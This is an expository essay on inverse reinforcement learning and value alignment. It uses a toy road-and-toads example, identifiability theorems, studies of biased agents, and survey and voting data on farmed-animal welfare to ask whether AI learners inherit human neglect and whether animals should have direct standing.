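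Suppose the designer marks both minutes and dead toads as bad. With only two roads, any shift towards the toad road kills more toads and any shift away from it takes more time, so the safest policy against the opponent is the drivers' own mixture, and the death toll stays at 1,762. If a third road beat the drivers' averages on both counts, the apprentice would improve on both. The gain for the toads would come from the designer's marking their deaths as bad, because the drivers' trips don't contain that information. (The algorithm can also run without an expert, in which case it uses only the designer's signs.) When Syed and Schapire call the apprentice "substantially better", they measure it by the expert's own unknown reward, and by these drivers' reward a better apprentice is one that arrives sooner.

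A learner can also outperform its demonstrator by using rankings. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argue that standard IRL ties the learner to the demonstrator's level because it looks for a reward function that justifies the demonstrations. They looked for one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. For each of eight Atari games, they ranked 12 recordings of programs still learning to play, from worst to best, and fitted a neural network to the rankings with the Bradley–Terry rule. They then trained a new player on the fitted reward, and it beat the best recording in seven of the eight games. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, against 32 for the best recording.

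Brown and colleagues judged the new player by the game score, though, which was also the basis for the rankings and for training the programs in the recordings. They also tried rankings from paid workers, who agreed with the true order on 63 to 88% of pairs, and the new player still beat the demonstrator in five games. But the workers had first read a short description of each game's goal. If someone ranks the drivers' trips from slowest to fastest, this method will extrapolate to trips faster than any driver has made, regardless of how many toads die.

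In the game Q\*bert, the player trained from recorded demonstrations found a repeatable way to score that appeared in none of the recordings, by inducing an enemy to jump off the edge of the board. The ability to find things nobody demonstrated makes such a learner useful, but it can also lead the learner to situations where a neglected feature takes values no demonstrator ever saw. The method can also fail, as in the game Hero, where the trained player scored nothing and the best recording scored 13,235. But failing at the demonstrators' goal doesn't make a learner give more weight to the features they neglected.

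### Averaging over many people

A learner trained on millions of people might average away individual mistakes, such as those of a callous or distracted driver. The mathematics behind this hope goes back to the first jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each member is independently right with the same probability, above one half. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time.

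The theorem's conclusion reverses when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If each person is right 40% of the time, a majority of the same group is right about 2% of the time, and a majority of a larger group is right even less often.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that votes can be correlated even when nobody influences anybody else, as in a secret ballot, because voters see the same evidence and use the same language and concepts. These correlations usually reinforce errors. A later version of the theorem allows for this by assuming only that people tend to be competent and that their errors are independent given their shared circumstances. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right then approaches the probability that the circumstances point towards the truth (plus half the probability that they point nowhere). In the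 entry's words, the group "cannot beat the facts". If shared circumstances mislead people on one moral question in five, the majority of a very large group will almost certainly be right on the other four and wrong on that one.

The same holds for weights. Suppose that the correct weight for a toad is 3, and write driver $i$'s weight as

$$w_i = 3 + c + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is a personal error that averages out to zero across drivers and $c$ is an error that they all share. As the number of drivers grows, the average weight approaches $3 + c$. Pooling removes the driver who swerves to hit toads and the one who once took a wrong turn. If nobody's driving lessons mentioned toads, and everyone grew up with adults who drove over them, $c$ may be close to $-3$, and pooling more drivers brings the average closer to zero. (The objection also needs a correct weight for the crowd to converge on, which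 a sceptic denies.)

Averaging across drivers doesn't make the learner act on a small minority's concern either. Suppose one driver in ten gives a dead toad a weight of 3 and the other nine give it a weight of 0. Together they take the toad road on 79.5% of trips and kill 1,589 toads per 1,000 trips. A learner that fits a single weight to the whole group gets 0.32, so the minority's concern does affect the learned reward function. But saving two minutes still outweighs killing two toads at 0.32 each, so the learner takes the toad road every time and kills 2,000 toads per 1,000 trips. The learner would change roads only if at least about 44% of the drivers cared as much as the minority does.

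## Telling neglect as a value from neglect as a mistake

The argument about the toad road assumed that the drivers know their trips kill toads. A learner cannot check this from the trips alone, and other drivers could make the same trips for quite different reasons.

### The same trips from different drivers

Suppose the drivers don't know about the toads, but each would drive three extra minutes to spare one ($w = 3$). To them, the two roads differ only in length, so they take the shorter one 88.1% of the time, exactly as indifferent drivers do. Once someone puts up a sign about the toads, they take the shorter road 1.8% of the time.

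Now suppose they have all heard about the toads but think of them on only one trip in ten. On that trip they take the toad road with a probability of 1.8%, and on the others with a probability of 88.1%:

$$P = 0.1 \times 0.018 + 0.9 \times 0.881 \approx 0.795$$

This share is the same as in a group where one driver in ten cares and always notices. A learner whose planner doesn't allow for inattention therefore infers the same weight, 0.32, which is about a ninth of the true weight.

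| Drivers | Weight of a toad | Toad road now | Toad road with a sign they can't miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know and don't care | 0 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Care but have never heard of the toads | 3 | 88.1% | 1.8% |
| Care but notice one time in ten | 3 | 79.5% | 1.8% |
| Always notice and care slightly | 0.32 | 79.5% | 79.5% |

The choice of planner affects how many toads die. With a weight of 0.32, the learner takes the toad road every time and kills more toads than the inattentive drivers do. If it knows that the drivers notice one time in ten, it recovers the weight of 3 and kills none. The learner can also make the opposite mistake. If the drivers always notice and care only slightly, a learner that assumes inattention will send them the long way, which adds two minutes to each trip to prevent a harm that they value at about 40 seconds.

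Varied data can sometimes separate these cases. Suppose a second road also saves two minutes but kills 20 toads per trip. Drivers who always notice the toads and give them a weight of 0.32 would take it about 1% of the time. Inattentive drivers would still take it 79% of the time, because they react only on trips when they notice (assuming that 20 toads are no easier to notice than two). Varying the number of toads doesn't separate ignorance from indifference, because a driver who doesn't know about the toads takes the shorter road equally often whether it kills two or 2,000, and so does a driver who doesn't care.

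### Any reward fits some planner

The difficulty is general, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy $\pi$. An observer sees only the policy, and has to work back to a pair for which

$$p(R) = \pi$$

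They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer cannot help. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. The drivers' behavior is therefore consistent with their wanting anything, given a suitable account of their mistakes.

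Unlike the harmless ambiguities, this ambiguity can reverse which trip counts as better. Armstrong and Mindermann build on an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show how far a machine's policy can fall short of the best possible result. For any policy, there is a reward function under which this shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy under any reward function.

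When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this principle helps here. They measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and found three absurd pairs among the simplest.

1. The drivers want nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs their actual habits regardless.
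2. The drivers are perfectly rational, and what they want is to drive exactly as they do. The reward is 1 for the turn they in fact take at each junction and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the turn with the highest reward.
3. The drivers are perfectly irrational. The reward is −1 for each turn they take and 0 for any other, and the planner always picks the lowest.

These pairs are simple because a short program can build each of them from any other pair that fits. The program runs the planner on the reward function to get the policy, then uses a few more lines to turn the policy into a planner or a reward function. So none of these pairs can be much longer than the simplest pair that fits.

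A fourth, more troubling construction reverses the sign of both halves of the pair that a sensible person would choose. The reversed pair fits equally well and is almost exactly as simple. On the toad road, drivers who like long journeys and reliably pick the road they like less would also produce 88.1%. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell what people want from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, because a complete account of human error has to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full planner would have to include this difference and very many others like it.

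They acknowledge that their result depends on the choice of programming language, which affects how long a program is. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. The proofs cover languages that express a few basic operations briefly, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to single out the sensible pair, though. Counting the program's running time leaves the absurd pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs above, but it allows combinations that explain half of a person's life in one absurd way and the other half in another.

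### Normative assumptions

People routinely attribute motives and mistakes to each other, and they often agree. Nobody believes, for example, that taxi drivers hate every turn they take. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as acting roughly rationally. They compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that a description of what is cannot, on its own, establish what ought to be.

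For the toad road, one such assumption might be that people who ignore a fact they know and have in mind don't care about it. Another might be that failing to act on a fact they have never heard is no evidence about their values. Both assumptions are sensible, but neither can be inferred from the trips.

Even looking inside a person's head would not show whether neglect is a value or a mistake unless we made further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and think his hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, because he seems confident, that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If we could read her reasoning as a program with clearly named variables, we could easily tell which she wanted. But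 we would first have to establish what the symbols in her brain refer to, which also requires assumptions.

Asking her doesn't fully settle it either. People's judgements about their own values change with the order of the questions, and people tend not to see their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite experiments by Slovic and Tversky, who asked people what the rational choice was in a puzzle about gambling. People disagreed, and some changed their answer after hearing an argument for the other choice.

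### Learning preferences from people who make mistakes

A less ambitious approach is to pick a small family of planners and use the data to choose among them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their motivating case is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

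They kept the noisy-choice rule and added two kinds of systematic error. The first is false belief: a person may plan on the basis of a wrong map of the world. The second is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $d$ steps away shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. If $k$ is 1 and a step is a day, \$110 tomorrow feels like \$55, so the person takes \$100 now. But \$110 in 31 days (3.44) beats \$100 in 30 days (3.23), so the same person plans to wait, and changes her mind when the day comes.

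Evans and colleagues put simulated people on a small grid map with places to eat. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, passes a donut store and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer path that avoids the store. A model that allows only random mistakes can explain both routes only as strange accidents. Their algorithm considered many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise, and calculated how probable each was, given the route. From Alice's detour it inferred that either she is very erratic, or she moderately prefers the café and didn't foresee the temptation.

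In another version, a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed. If she firmly believed it was open, the best explanation for her route is that she wanted noodles. If she lacked that belief, her liking for noodles makes no difference to her route, so the route fits any value she might place on them equally well. Likewise, the behavior of the driver who has never heard of the toads fits any value the driver might place on them equally well.

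The third example is the most relevant to neglect. A person visits the donut store twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because temptation could explain the donut visits. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. So a person's most frequent choice may not be the one they value most.

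To test these inferences, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 people rated four explanations and gave the highest ratings to those based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing what the walker knew, and the three most common types of explanation matched the algorithm's top three. In the third, 50 people saw the visits to the store and the café, and 54% (±7 points) inferred a preference for the café. That is close to the algorithm's 59%, but also compatible with an even split.

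These are small experiments on a toy map. The simulated walkers had no true preferences to check against, so the test was whether the algorithm agreed with human judges. Evans and colleagues say the field needs other standards. They built in what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, that a person's values are the ones she has before discounting, and checked it against people who probably share it. Someone else could hold that Alice really wants donuts and only likes to think of herself as a café-goer.

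Planners like this one also assume that people's habits stay the same over time, according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. That assumption would fail once drivers learned about the toads. If half the recorded trips come from before the sign and half from after, the drivers take the toad road on 45% of them. A learner that fits a single weight gets about 1.1, which doesn't describe the drivers either before or after the sign.

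Better models of human error also carry a risk. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) modelled a recommendation system with different amounts of information about its users. They concluded that a system is more dangerous when it knows people's irrationalities than when it knows their values, because it can exploit people without giving them anything of value in return. They prefer that AI learn values directly, rather than learn biases first and then deduce values from behaviour.

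### Calibrating, intervening and asking

Another way to find the right planner is to watch people where their goals aren't in doubt. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes several methods of this kind. In one, Milliken and Hollinger estimated how skilled drivers were by assuming that nobody wants to hit an obstacle. In the village, a learner could record how often drivers hit potholes. If they hit nine in ten on unlit roads, they probably fail to see most of the toads there too. This works for potholes because everyone agrees that hitting one is bad. The learner couldn't calibrate on toads this way unless it already knew that drivers want to avoid them.

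An observer can also change something and watch what happens. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed people who repeatedly choose among options of unknown quality, such as restaurants. Suppose a diner mistakes half of all bad meals for good ones. If a restaurant serves good meals 20% of the time, she will think it does so 60% of the time. Her visits then follow exactly the same pattern as those of a diner who judges meals correctly in a town where the restaurant really is good 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the visits can tell the two diners apart better than chance.

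They then considered confirmation bias, in which a diner discounts bad meals more heavily the more she already likes the restaurant. An observer can identify her by arranging a long enough run of bad meals, because an unbiased diner stops coming and she doesn't. The test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on what the person believes. If a diner recognizes every bad meal but mistakes some good ones for bad, she sees a run of bad meals just as an unbiased diner would. The guarantee also applies only to distinguishing the two types of diner the researchers specified, so any other type would need its own test.

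When people neglect something, the natural intervention is to tell them about it. After a sign goes up on the toad road, drivers with a weight of 3 take the road on about 1 trip in 55, and indifferent drivers take it on about 48 in 55. Ten trips per driver would then be enough to tell most of them apart, but without the sign even a million trips would not be. When the cause is inattention rather than ignorance, a reminder on every trip has the same effect.

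People who avoid the facts may not read the sign, but how they treat the information is evidence of whether they care. An indifferent driver has little reason to switch off a toad alert, unless the noise annoys her. Someone who goes out of her way not to hear the number probably suspects that it would bother her.

Even interpreting how people react to information requires an assumption. A driver who changes roads after reading the sign may have cared about toads all along, or the sign may have given her a new value. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar problem with advertisements. A machine could show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the product and conclude that they really like it. We can say that the advertisements overrode their preferences only if we assume that their earlier preferences are the real ones. It is easy to assume that a sign giving a number changes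 only drivers' beliefs, but drivers might reasonably disagree about whether the same is true of a campaign film with music and dying toads.

Regret is useful evidence when people know the facts but act against their own judgement. A smoker who wants to quit and a contented smoker may smoke in the same way, but only the first throws away the packet or pays for a course to stop. Beth's detour is similar evidence, because she gives something up to keep herself from a choice she would otherwise make. If a driver who knows about the toads takes the short road when she is late but later gives money for a toad tunnel, the donation gives the learner evidence that she cares about the toads, which her trips alone do not provide.

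Sometimes a learner can neither inform people of what they may have missed nor ask them about it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping all the reward functions that fit the evidence and choosing the action that does best under the worst of them. Suppose the learner doesn't know whether the drivers know about the toads, so $w$ could be anything from 0 to 3. In the worst case, hitting the toads is as bad as six extra minutes of driving, while the other road adds only two minutes, so a cautious learner takes the longer road. But someone had to set the upper limit at 3 and include toads among the features. Without such limits, the set would also contain reward functions that favor hitting as many toads as possible.

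### What people say about farmed animals and what they buy

The best-documented gap between people's stated judgements and their conduct concerns farmed animals. The *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) polled 1,094 US adults in October 2017. Of those with an opinion, 87.3% agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, and 69.6% felt some discomfort about how the food industry uses animals. A ban on factory farming had 48.9% support, and a ban on slaughterhouses 47.4%. Yet 97.5% also agreed that eating animals is a personal choice, and few Americans are vegetarians.

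Some of the neglect is probably due to ignorance. In the same survey, 58.0% thought that most farmed animals are treated well, and 75.4% said they usually buy animal products from animals treated humanely. The campaign group Mercy For Animals says 99% of animal products come from factory farms. In a poll reported in *Research and Surveys on Food & Farming Systems*, from the American animal-protection charity ASPCA, only 20.9% of people under 30 and 11.0% of those over 30 knew that most meat, eggs and dairy in shops come from factory farms.

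But more people thought their own food was humane than thought most farmed animals were treated well, which ignorance alone doesn't explain. Anthis's organisation, the Sentience Institute, suggested a "psychological refuge effect", in which people who care about animals justify what they eat by wrongly assuming that it is ethically produced. We cannot tell from the survey whether this was avoidance or ignorance, because nobody gave the respondents the facts and then watched what they bought.

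There are strong reasons to doubt the support for bans. Anthis left out people with no opinion, and counting them lowers support for closing slaughterhouses from 47% to 43%. He also asked the questions in a fixed order and worded few of them in reverse. Norwood and Murray repeated the question in 2018 and asked supporters whether they had understood that they could not eat meat without slaughterhouses, and 27.1% said they had not.

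Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* reports a different test, in which people read an argument on each side before answering. In a survey of 700 people, support for a slaughterhouse ban was 20.4%, and 7.9% in the half of the sample that also had to explain their answer. In a second survey, of 2,698 people, support was 15.7%, with 67.7% opposed. Rethink Priorities thinks people may agree with a broad statement out of politeness, or to show that they dislike the present system.

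The lower figures don't cleanly measure people's values either. The argument against the ban stated that "the practices in place are humane", a belief that the other surveys suggest many people hold wrongly. Someone who opposed the ban for that reason was relying on a disputed factual claim. All these surveys support Armstrong and Mindermann's doubts about self-assessment, because a learner that took people's stated judgements as true of their values would infer different values from each wording.

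Unlike survey answers, votes can raise the prices people pay. In 2018, 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which required cage-free housing for all hens whose eggs are sold in the state, although 70% of the eggs sold there came from caged hens. Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, compared supermarket sales with the results in 19,061 voting precincts. The typical shopper was willing to pay 11 cents extra for a dozen cage-free eggs, which cost \$1.06 extra. But the median voter valued the law at about \$20 a year, including \$17 for improving the hens' lives.

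On Woolley's explanation, people can buy caged eggs and vote against cages without being indifferent to hens or making a mistake. Buying one dozen cage-free eggs changes almost nothing for hens, whereas a vote decides how the whole market will treat them. A learner that trained only on purchases, and assumed that people buy whatever they want for the world, would wrongly conclude that shoppers hardly care about cages. The error would be in its planner, which is wrong about what shoppers think their purchases can achieve.

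A laboratory experiment gave a less clear-cut result. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) sold people snacks for real money, including cookies made with cage-free eggs and cheaper ones made with ordinary eggs. The participants then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their group. Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that about 80% of the people who had chosen a snack with caged eggs voted to ban such snacks. Even when participants had clear information about the eggs, the share voting for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of snacks bought.

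If people vote for bans because a ban helps more animals than one purchase does, the gap between votes and purchases should be wider in larger groups, but it was wider in groups of about five than in groups of about 50. This counts against Woolley's explanation, although even 50 people eating cookies affect very few hens, so the difference in scale may have been too small to matter. That leaves Lusk with the possibility that people have different preferences as shoppers and as voters. The votes may overstate how much people would give up, because between 22% and 43% of those who had bought a cookie bought nothing after a ban.

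Purchases also depend on what shops sell. Caged hens recently produced 14% of the eggs bought in Britain, according to The Ecologist's *Paltry sales as shoppers shun cage eggs*, whereas about half of all hens were in cages a decade earlier. Several large supermarkets had stopped selling shell eggs from caged hens. A learner given only the sales figures would infer that shoppers had come to care much more about hens, when many had only lost the cheaper option. The noisy-choice rule avoids this error only if the learner's data include which eggs were on sale.

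### What a better planner can correct

A better planner deals best with two of the four sources of neglect, ignorance and inattention. If the learner models what people know and notice, it can infer from their behaviour after a sign or a reminder that they give toads a weight of 3. This still depends on the normative assumption that people's choices are a better guide to their values when they have the facts in mind. Few people would reject that assumption, and most drivers would probably endorse it for themselves.

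A planner can represent a person's avoidance of information, but it can't determine whether that avoidance is a value or a mistake. Switching off the toad alert shows that someone doesn't want to think about the toads, and suggests that she might also want them to live. The learner could act on the wish she has or on the one she would have if she let herself look, and choosing between them requires a normative assumption. People who buy factory-farmed meat and believe without checking that it is humane may well be in her position. People could settle the question themselves if someone asked whether they want the machine to respect their avoidance, but some of them would avoid that question too.

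Indifference remains. Suppose that the drivers have read the sign, see a reminder on every trip, express no regret, think that toads don't matter and still take the toad road 88.1% of the time. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a designer can still give them a weight of 3 and a planner in which people fail to respond to the value of toads. That pair fits every trip, but so does a pair in which people fail to respond to the value of lampposts, and nothing in the drivers' conduct favours one over the other. The designer chose toads because he already believed that toads matter, which is exactly what he and the drivers disagree about. (Idealizing people's values by asking what they would want after much more reflection takes further assumptions, about what counts as reflecting well.)

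A moral realist can say that the designer is right if toads matter. But evidence that they matter would have to come from facts about toads and from moral argument, and a record of the drivers' choices contains neither. Reading the zero as the drivers' real value is also a normative assumption, because it treats the choices of informed people as settling what they value. That assumption is much less controversial, and under it a learner with a perfect planner gives the toads a weight of zero.

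## Whose interests the learner serves

The machine's choice of road affects the toads' interests whatever the drivers think, so a designer could have the machine consider the toads directly. Deciding whether it should requires distinguishing the people a learner observes, the people its designers want it to serve, and all those its actions affect.

| System | Learns from | Serves | Also affects |
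|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi route model | Taxi drivers | Their passengers | People living beside the road |
| Self-driving car that copies its occupants' settings | The occupants | The occupants | Everyone who bears the pollution |
| Chatbot that plans menus | Annotators | Users | The animals on the menu |
| Robot that runs a livestock farm | The farm's managers | Owners and customers | The animals |

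The car and farm examples come from the risk researcher Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He cites an estimate that a self-driving car's energy use per mile varies by 13% with its programming. A car that learns from its occupants may choose speed, to the detriment of everyone else. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and Baum thinks they could make the animals' lives worse if the callousness of management replaces the empathy of human farmhands.

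People in the last column can sometimes move to another. For example, residents who dislike the traffic can complain to the council or add to the route planner's data by using it. A pig can do neither, so it stays in the last column unless someone decides to move it.

### Serving preferences instead of copying conduct

Stuart Russell, whose 2000 paper with Ng set out the general problem of IRL, has a reply to the worry about inherited neglect. He argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should satisfy people's preferences and treat their behaviour only as evidence of those preferences. Russell's first principle, as given in *Free Will and Machines* (Li, 2021), is that a machine should have no goal except to satisfy what people prefer as fully as it can. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) gives two more principles from an earlier article of his, that the machine starts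 out uncertain about what people value and that it learns more by observing their choices.

Plain IRL doesn't distinguish serving people from copying them. Spielberg and Azaria (2021) point out in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety* that a machine that adopts a person's reward function as its own might learn that it should have a cup of coffee in the morning. Cooperative IRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, has the person act as a teacher and makes the person's reward the shared goal, so the machine brings the person the coffee.

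Russell uses the word "preferences" broadly. In a passage that Li quotes, they cover "everything you might care about", which can include strangers and animals. A driver may take the toad road because one more car makes little difference, and still want the toads to live. A machine that copies her turns will kill toads, but one that serves her preferences could look for a way to spare them.

Animals still count only as far as people care about them. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious, but serves it for dinner because it doesn't understand that the family values the pet for its company. The robot has misjudged the owners' values, and it would make no such error by cooking a chicken that nobody loves. Sarma and Hay admit that the line between the animals people love and those they eat is "far from obvious", especially on a farm, where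 one animal may be both.

Russell deals with ill will between people in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) hosts. He starts from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If people agree about how likely future events are, then any policy that cannot be improved for one person without making another worse off maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i U_i \qquad\text{with, for example,}\qquad U_i = W_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij} W_j$$

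Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight of person $i$ in the sum, $W_i$ is how well that person's own life goes, and $c_{ij}$ is how much person $i$ cares about person $j$'s well-being. The second formula is a simple way to write concern for others, and the theorem doesn't depend on it. Russell suggests setting "negative-altruism preferences", such as sadism and envy, to zero, so any negative $c_{ij}$ becomes 0. A sadist then counts as an indifferent person, and the change doesn't affect how an already indifferent person counts.

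How much the indifference matters depends on who the victim is. Collecting the terms gives the total weight on the welfare of a person $j$ as

$$\alpha_j + \sum_{i \neq j} \alpha_i c_{ij}$$

Person $j$ still has $\alpha_j$ even if nobody else cares about her. So a machine that serves everyone could protect enslaved people in a society of indifferent slave owners, provided that it counts the preferences of the enslaved. A toad has no $\alpha$ of its own, so its total weight is only the sum of people's concern for it, which is zero if everyone is indifferent. To have an $\alpha$ is to have *standing*, which means that a decision procedure counts one's interests or views directly.

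### When only a few people care

Indirect concern for animals can still protect them. Suppose 1,000 villagers each drive to town once a day, and one route planner serves them all. The toad road saves them 2,000 minutes a day in total and kills 2,000 toads. Most villagers don't care, but each of the others would give up half an hour a day to have all the toads spared, no matter who is driving. If the planner counts everybody's minutes equally, it will avoid the toad road once 67 villagers care.

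If 100 villagers care, their concern is worth 3,000 minutes and the planner sends everyone the long way, but if only 50 care, it is worth 1,500 and the planner keeps the short road, where the toads die. The planner switches at 67 people, just under 7% of the village. The learner that fitted a single weight to the drivers' own turns changed roads only when about 44% of them cared. The cases assume different strengths of concern, but the thresholds differ mainly because a driver's turns reflect her concern only on her own trips, whereas the planner counts it on everyone's.

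This is a substantial point in Russell's favour, and California's vote on cage-free eggs is similar evidence. A machine that served those voters' preferences would have had reason to get the hens out of cages.

The protection is fragile. If the village doubles in size and the same 100 people care just as much, the drivers' savings rise to 4,000 minutes and outweigh that concern, though nothing about the toads has changed. A toad that suffers twice as much gets no more weight unless people notice and mind. The planner also has to find out about the 100 villagers' concern, which may show only in donations or votes. And for farmed salmon, which shoppers hardly think about, there may be very little concern to count.

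### Choices that come before any learning

Baum examines the hope that a machine which learns from society will spare its designers from imposing their own morality. One motive is fairness. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Another is that many engineers would rather not deal with ethics. Baum replies that society has no single view for a machine to find. What the machine learns depends on standing (whose values count), measurement (how it identifies those values) and aggregation (how it combines them), and people must decide all three before the learning starts.

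To illustrate the problem of measurement, he describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will go fast, while one that learns from a questionnaire will save energy. Either method could be said to capture her real view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses. The discount rates ranged from −6%, at which the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, at which the future counts for nothing.

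Combining people's preferences by majority vote may not produce a favourite. If three people rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. Microsoft's chatbot Tay in effect gave equal weight to each message instead of each person, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities.

Standing is the hardest of the three to delegate. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. A designer who wants the machine to work out whether animals should count must first decide whom the machine will learn from. If it learns only from humans, their present neglect of animals will influence the answer. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik add, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, that work on value alignment often combines people's views implicitly, so developers may be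 making these choices without realizing it.

Seth Baum's argument shows that nobody can avoid deciding who has standing, though not that toads should have it. A designer who counts only humans may be right, but needs a reason, just as one who counts toads does.

### The case for counting animals directly

Peter Singer and Tse Yip Fai think the field has mostly left this decision unexamined. For *Including animals in ethics applied to AI* (2023), they reviewed 77 university courses on AI or computer ethics and found none that discussed animals. Seven of more than 200 papers and books on AI ethics and alignment discussed them, as did one of 72 statements of AI principles, the Serbian government's. The welfare of hypothetical conscious machines came up far more often. *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (Ziesche, 2021) reports that a draft of the European Commission's guidelines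 for trustworthy AI mentioned harm to animals, but that the final version left this out.

Counts of this kind show that people who write about AI neglect animals. The argument for giving animals direct standing is moral. Many animals can suffer, AI systems already affect them in large numbers, and their suffering is just as bad for them when people don't mind it. Ziesche calls aligning machines with human values alone speciesism, an unjustified disadvantage based on species. With direct standing, a toad's interests would have their own weight in the sum. If the designer counts a toad's death as worse than a driver losing one minute, the planner takes the long road even in a village where nobody cares about toads.

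A defender of the human-centred approach can accept that toads matter and still argue that people disagree about how much, and that a company which builds its own answer into a machine used by millions imposes that answer on everyone else. If the machine serves people's preferences instead, reformers have to persuade the public, as the campaign for California's hens did, and the machine's behaviour changes when the public's preferences do. People can also complain when a machine misjudges them. Toads can't, so an error in the weight it gives them could last, and with very large numbers of animals even a small error could outweigh every human concern.

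These are good reasons for caution about who sets the weight, but weaker reasons for setting it at zero, since someone imposes that choice too. The appeal to fairness rests, as Baum states it, on the principle that individuals should have a say in decisions that affect them, and toads are among those affected. The defender can reply that a say belongs to beings with views about how to live together, and toads have none. But adults must respect the interests of children too young to vote, and nobody thinks that how much those interests count depends entirely on how many adults care.

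One compromise is to build in a minimum level of concern for animals. Singer, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, argue that we should prevent harm to animals when we can do so at no significant cost, and so have strong reasons to give AI systems at least a basic level of concern for them. That would stop the learner from taking the new road that saves one second and kills 1,000 toads. Whether it would also rule out a road that saves two minutes depends on what counts as a significant cost. According to PhilPeople's summary of their 2026 reply to critics, they chose "basic" concern for pragmatic reasons and agree that some systems should show more.

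### Learning from the animals themselves

A designer could try to learn a toad's reward weights from the behaviour of toads instead of choosing them. IRL doesn't require a human demonstrator, and researchers have fitted it to the behaviour of laboratory worms and mice. So some of the beings that people neglect do supply data, and the gap in the data comes from whose behaviour a designer collects.

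Suppose a hen can enter either of two pens, identical except that one has a nest box, and she chooses the pen with the nest box as often as the drivers chose the shorter road. Under the same rule and noise scale, the nest box is then worth two units to her.

The hen's planner is harder to model correctly than the driver's. Baum observes that designers don't know what it is like to be a cow or a frog, so they have to make sweeping assumptions. Toads keep walking onto the road because they don't know what a car is. A learner that assumed they did know would infer that they hardly mind being run over. Ziesche notes that animals' short-term choices can be a poor guide to their welfare, as when they lick their wounds or eat food that harms them.

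He also recommends evidence from the science of animal welfare: stress hormones, body temperature, facial expressions and movements recorded by implanted tags or cameras. He would give an AI the raw data instead of people's conclusions, because people who eat animals are biased about them. This would remove one source of neglect. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to hens too, so an AI can't infer what a hen wants from raw data without assumptions about how hens err. The people who supply those assumptions may well eat eggs and so have the same bias.

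Sarma and Hay offer a possible source for some of them. They divide human values into values that people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. For the shared values, they use the seven emotional systems listed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. A learner could start from these and refine them by observing people, and so need fewer examples. They suggest, but didn't run, a test comparing the goals IRL infers from videos of humans with those it infers from videos of other mammals.

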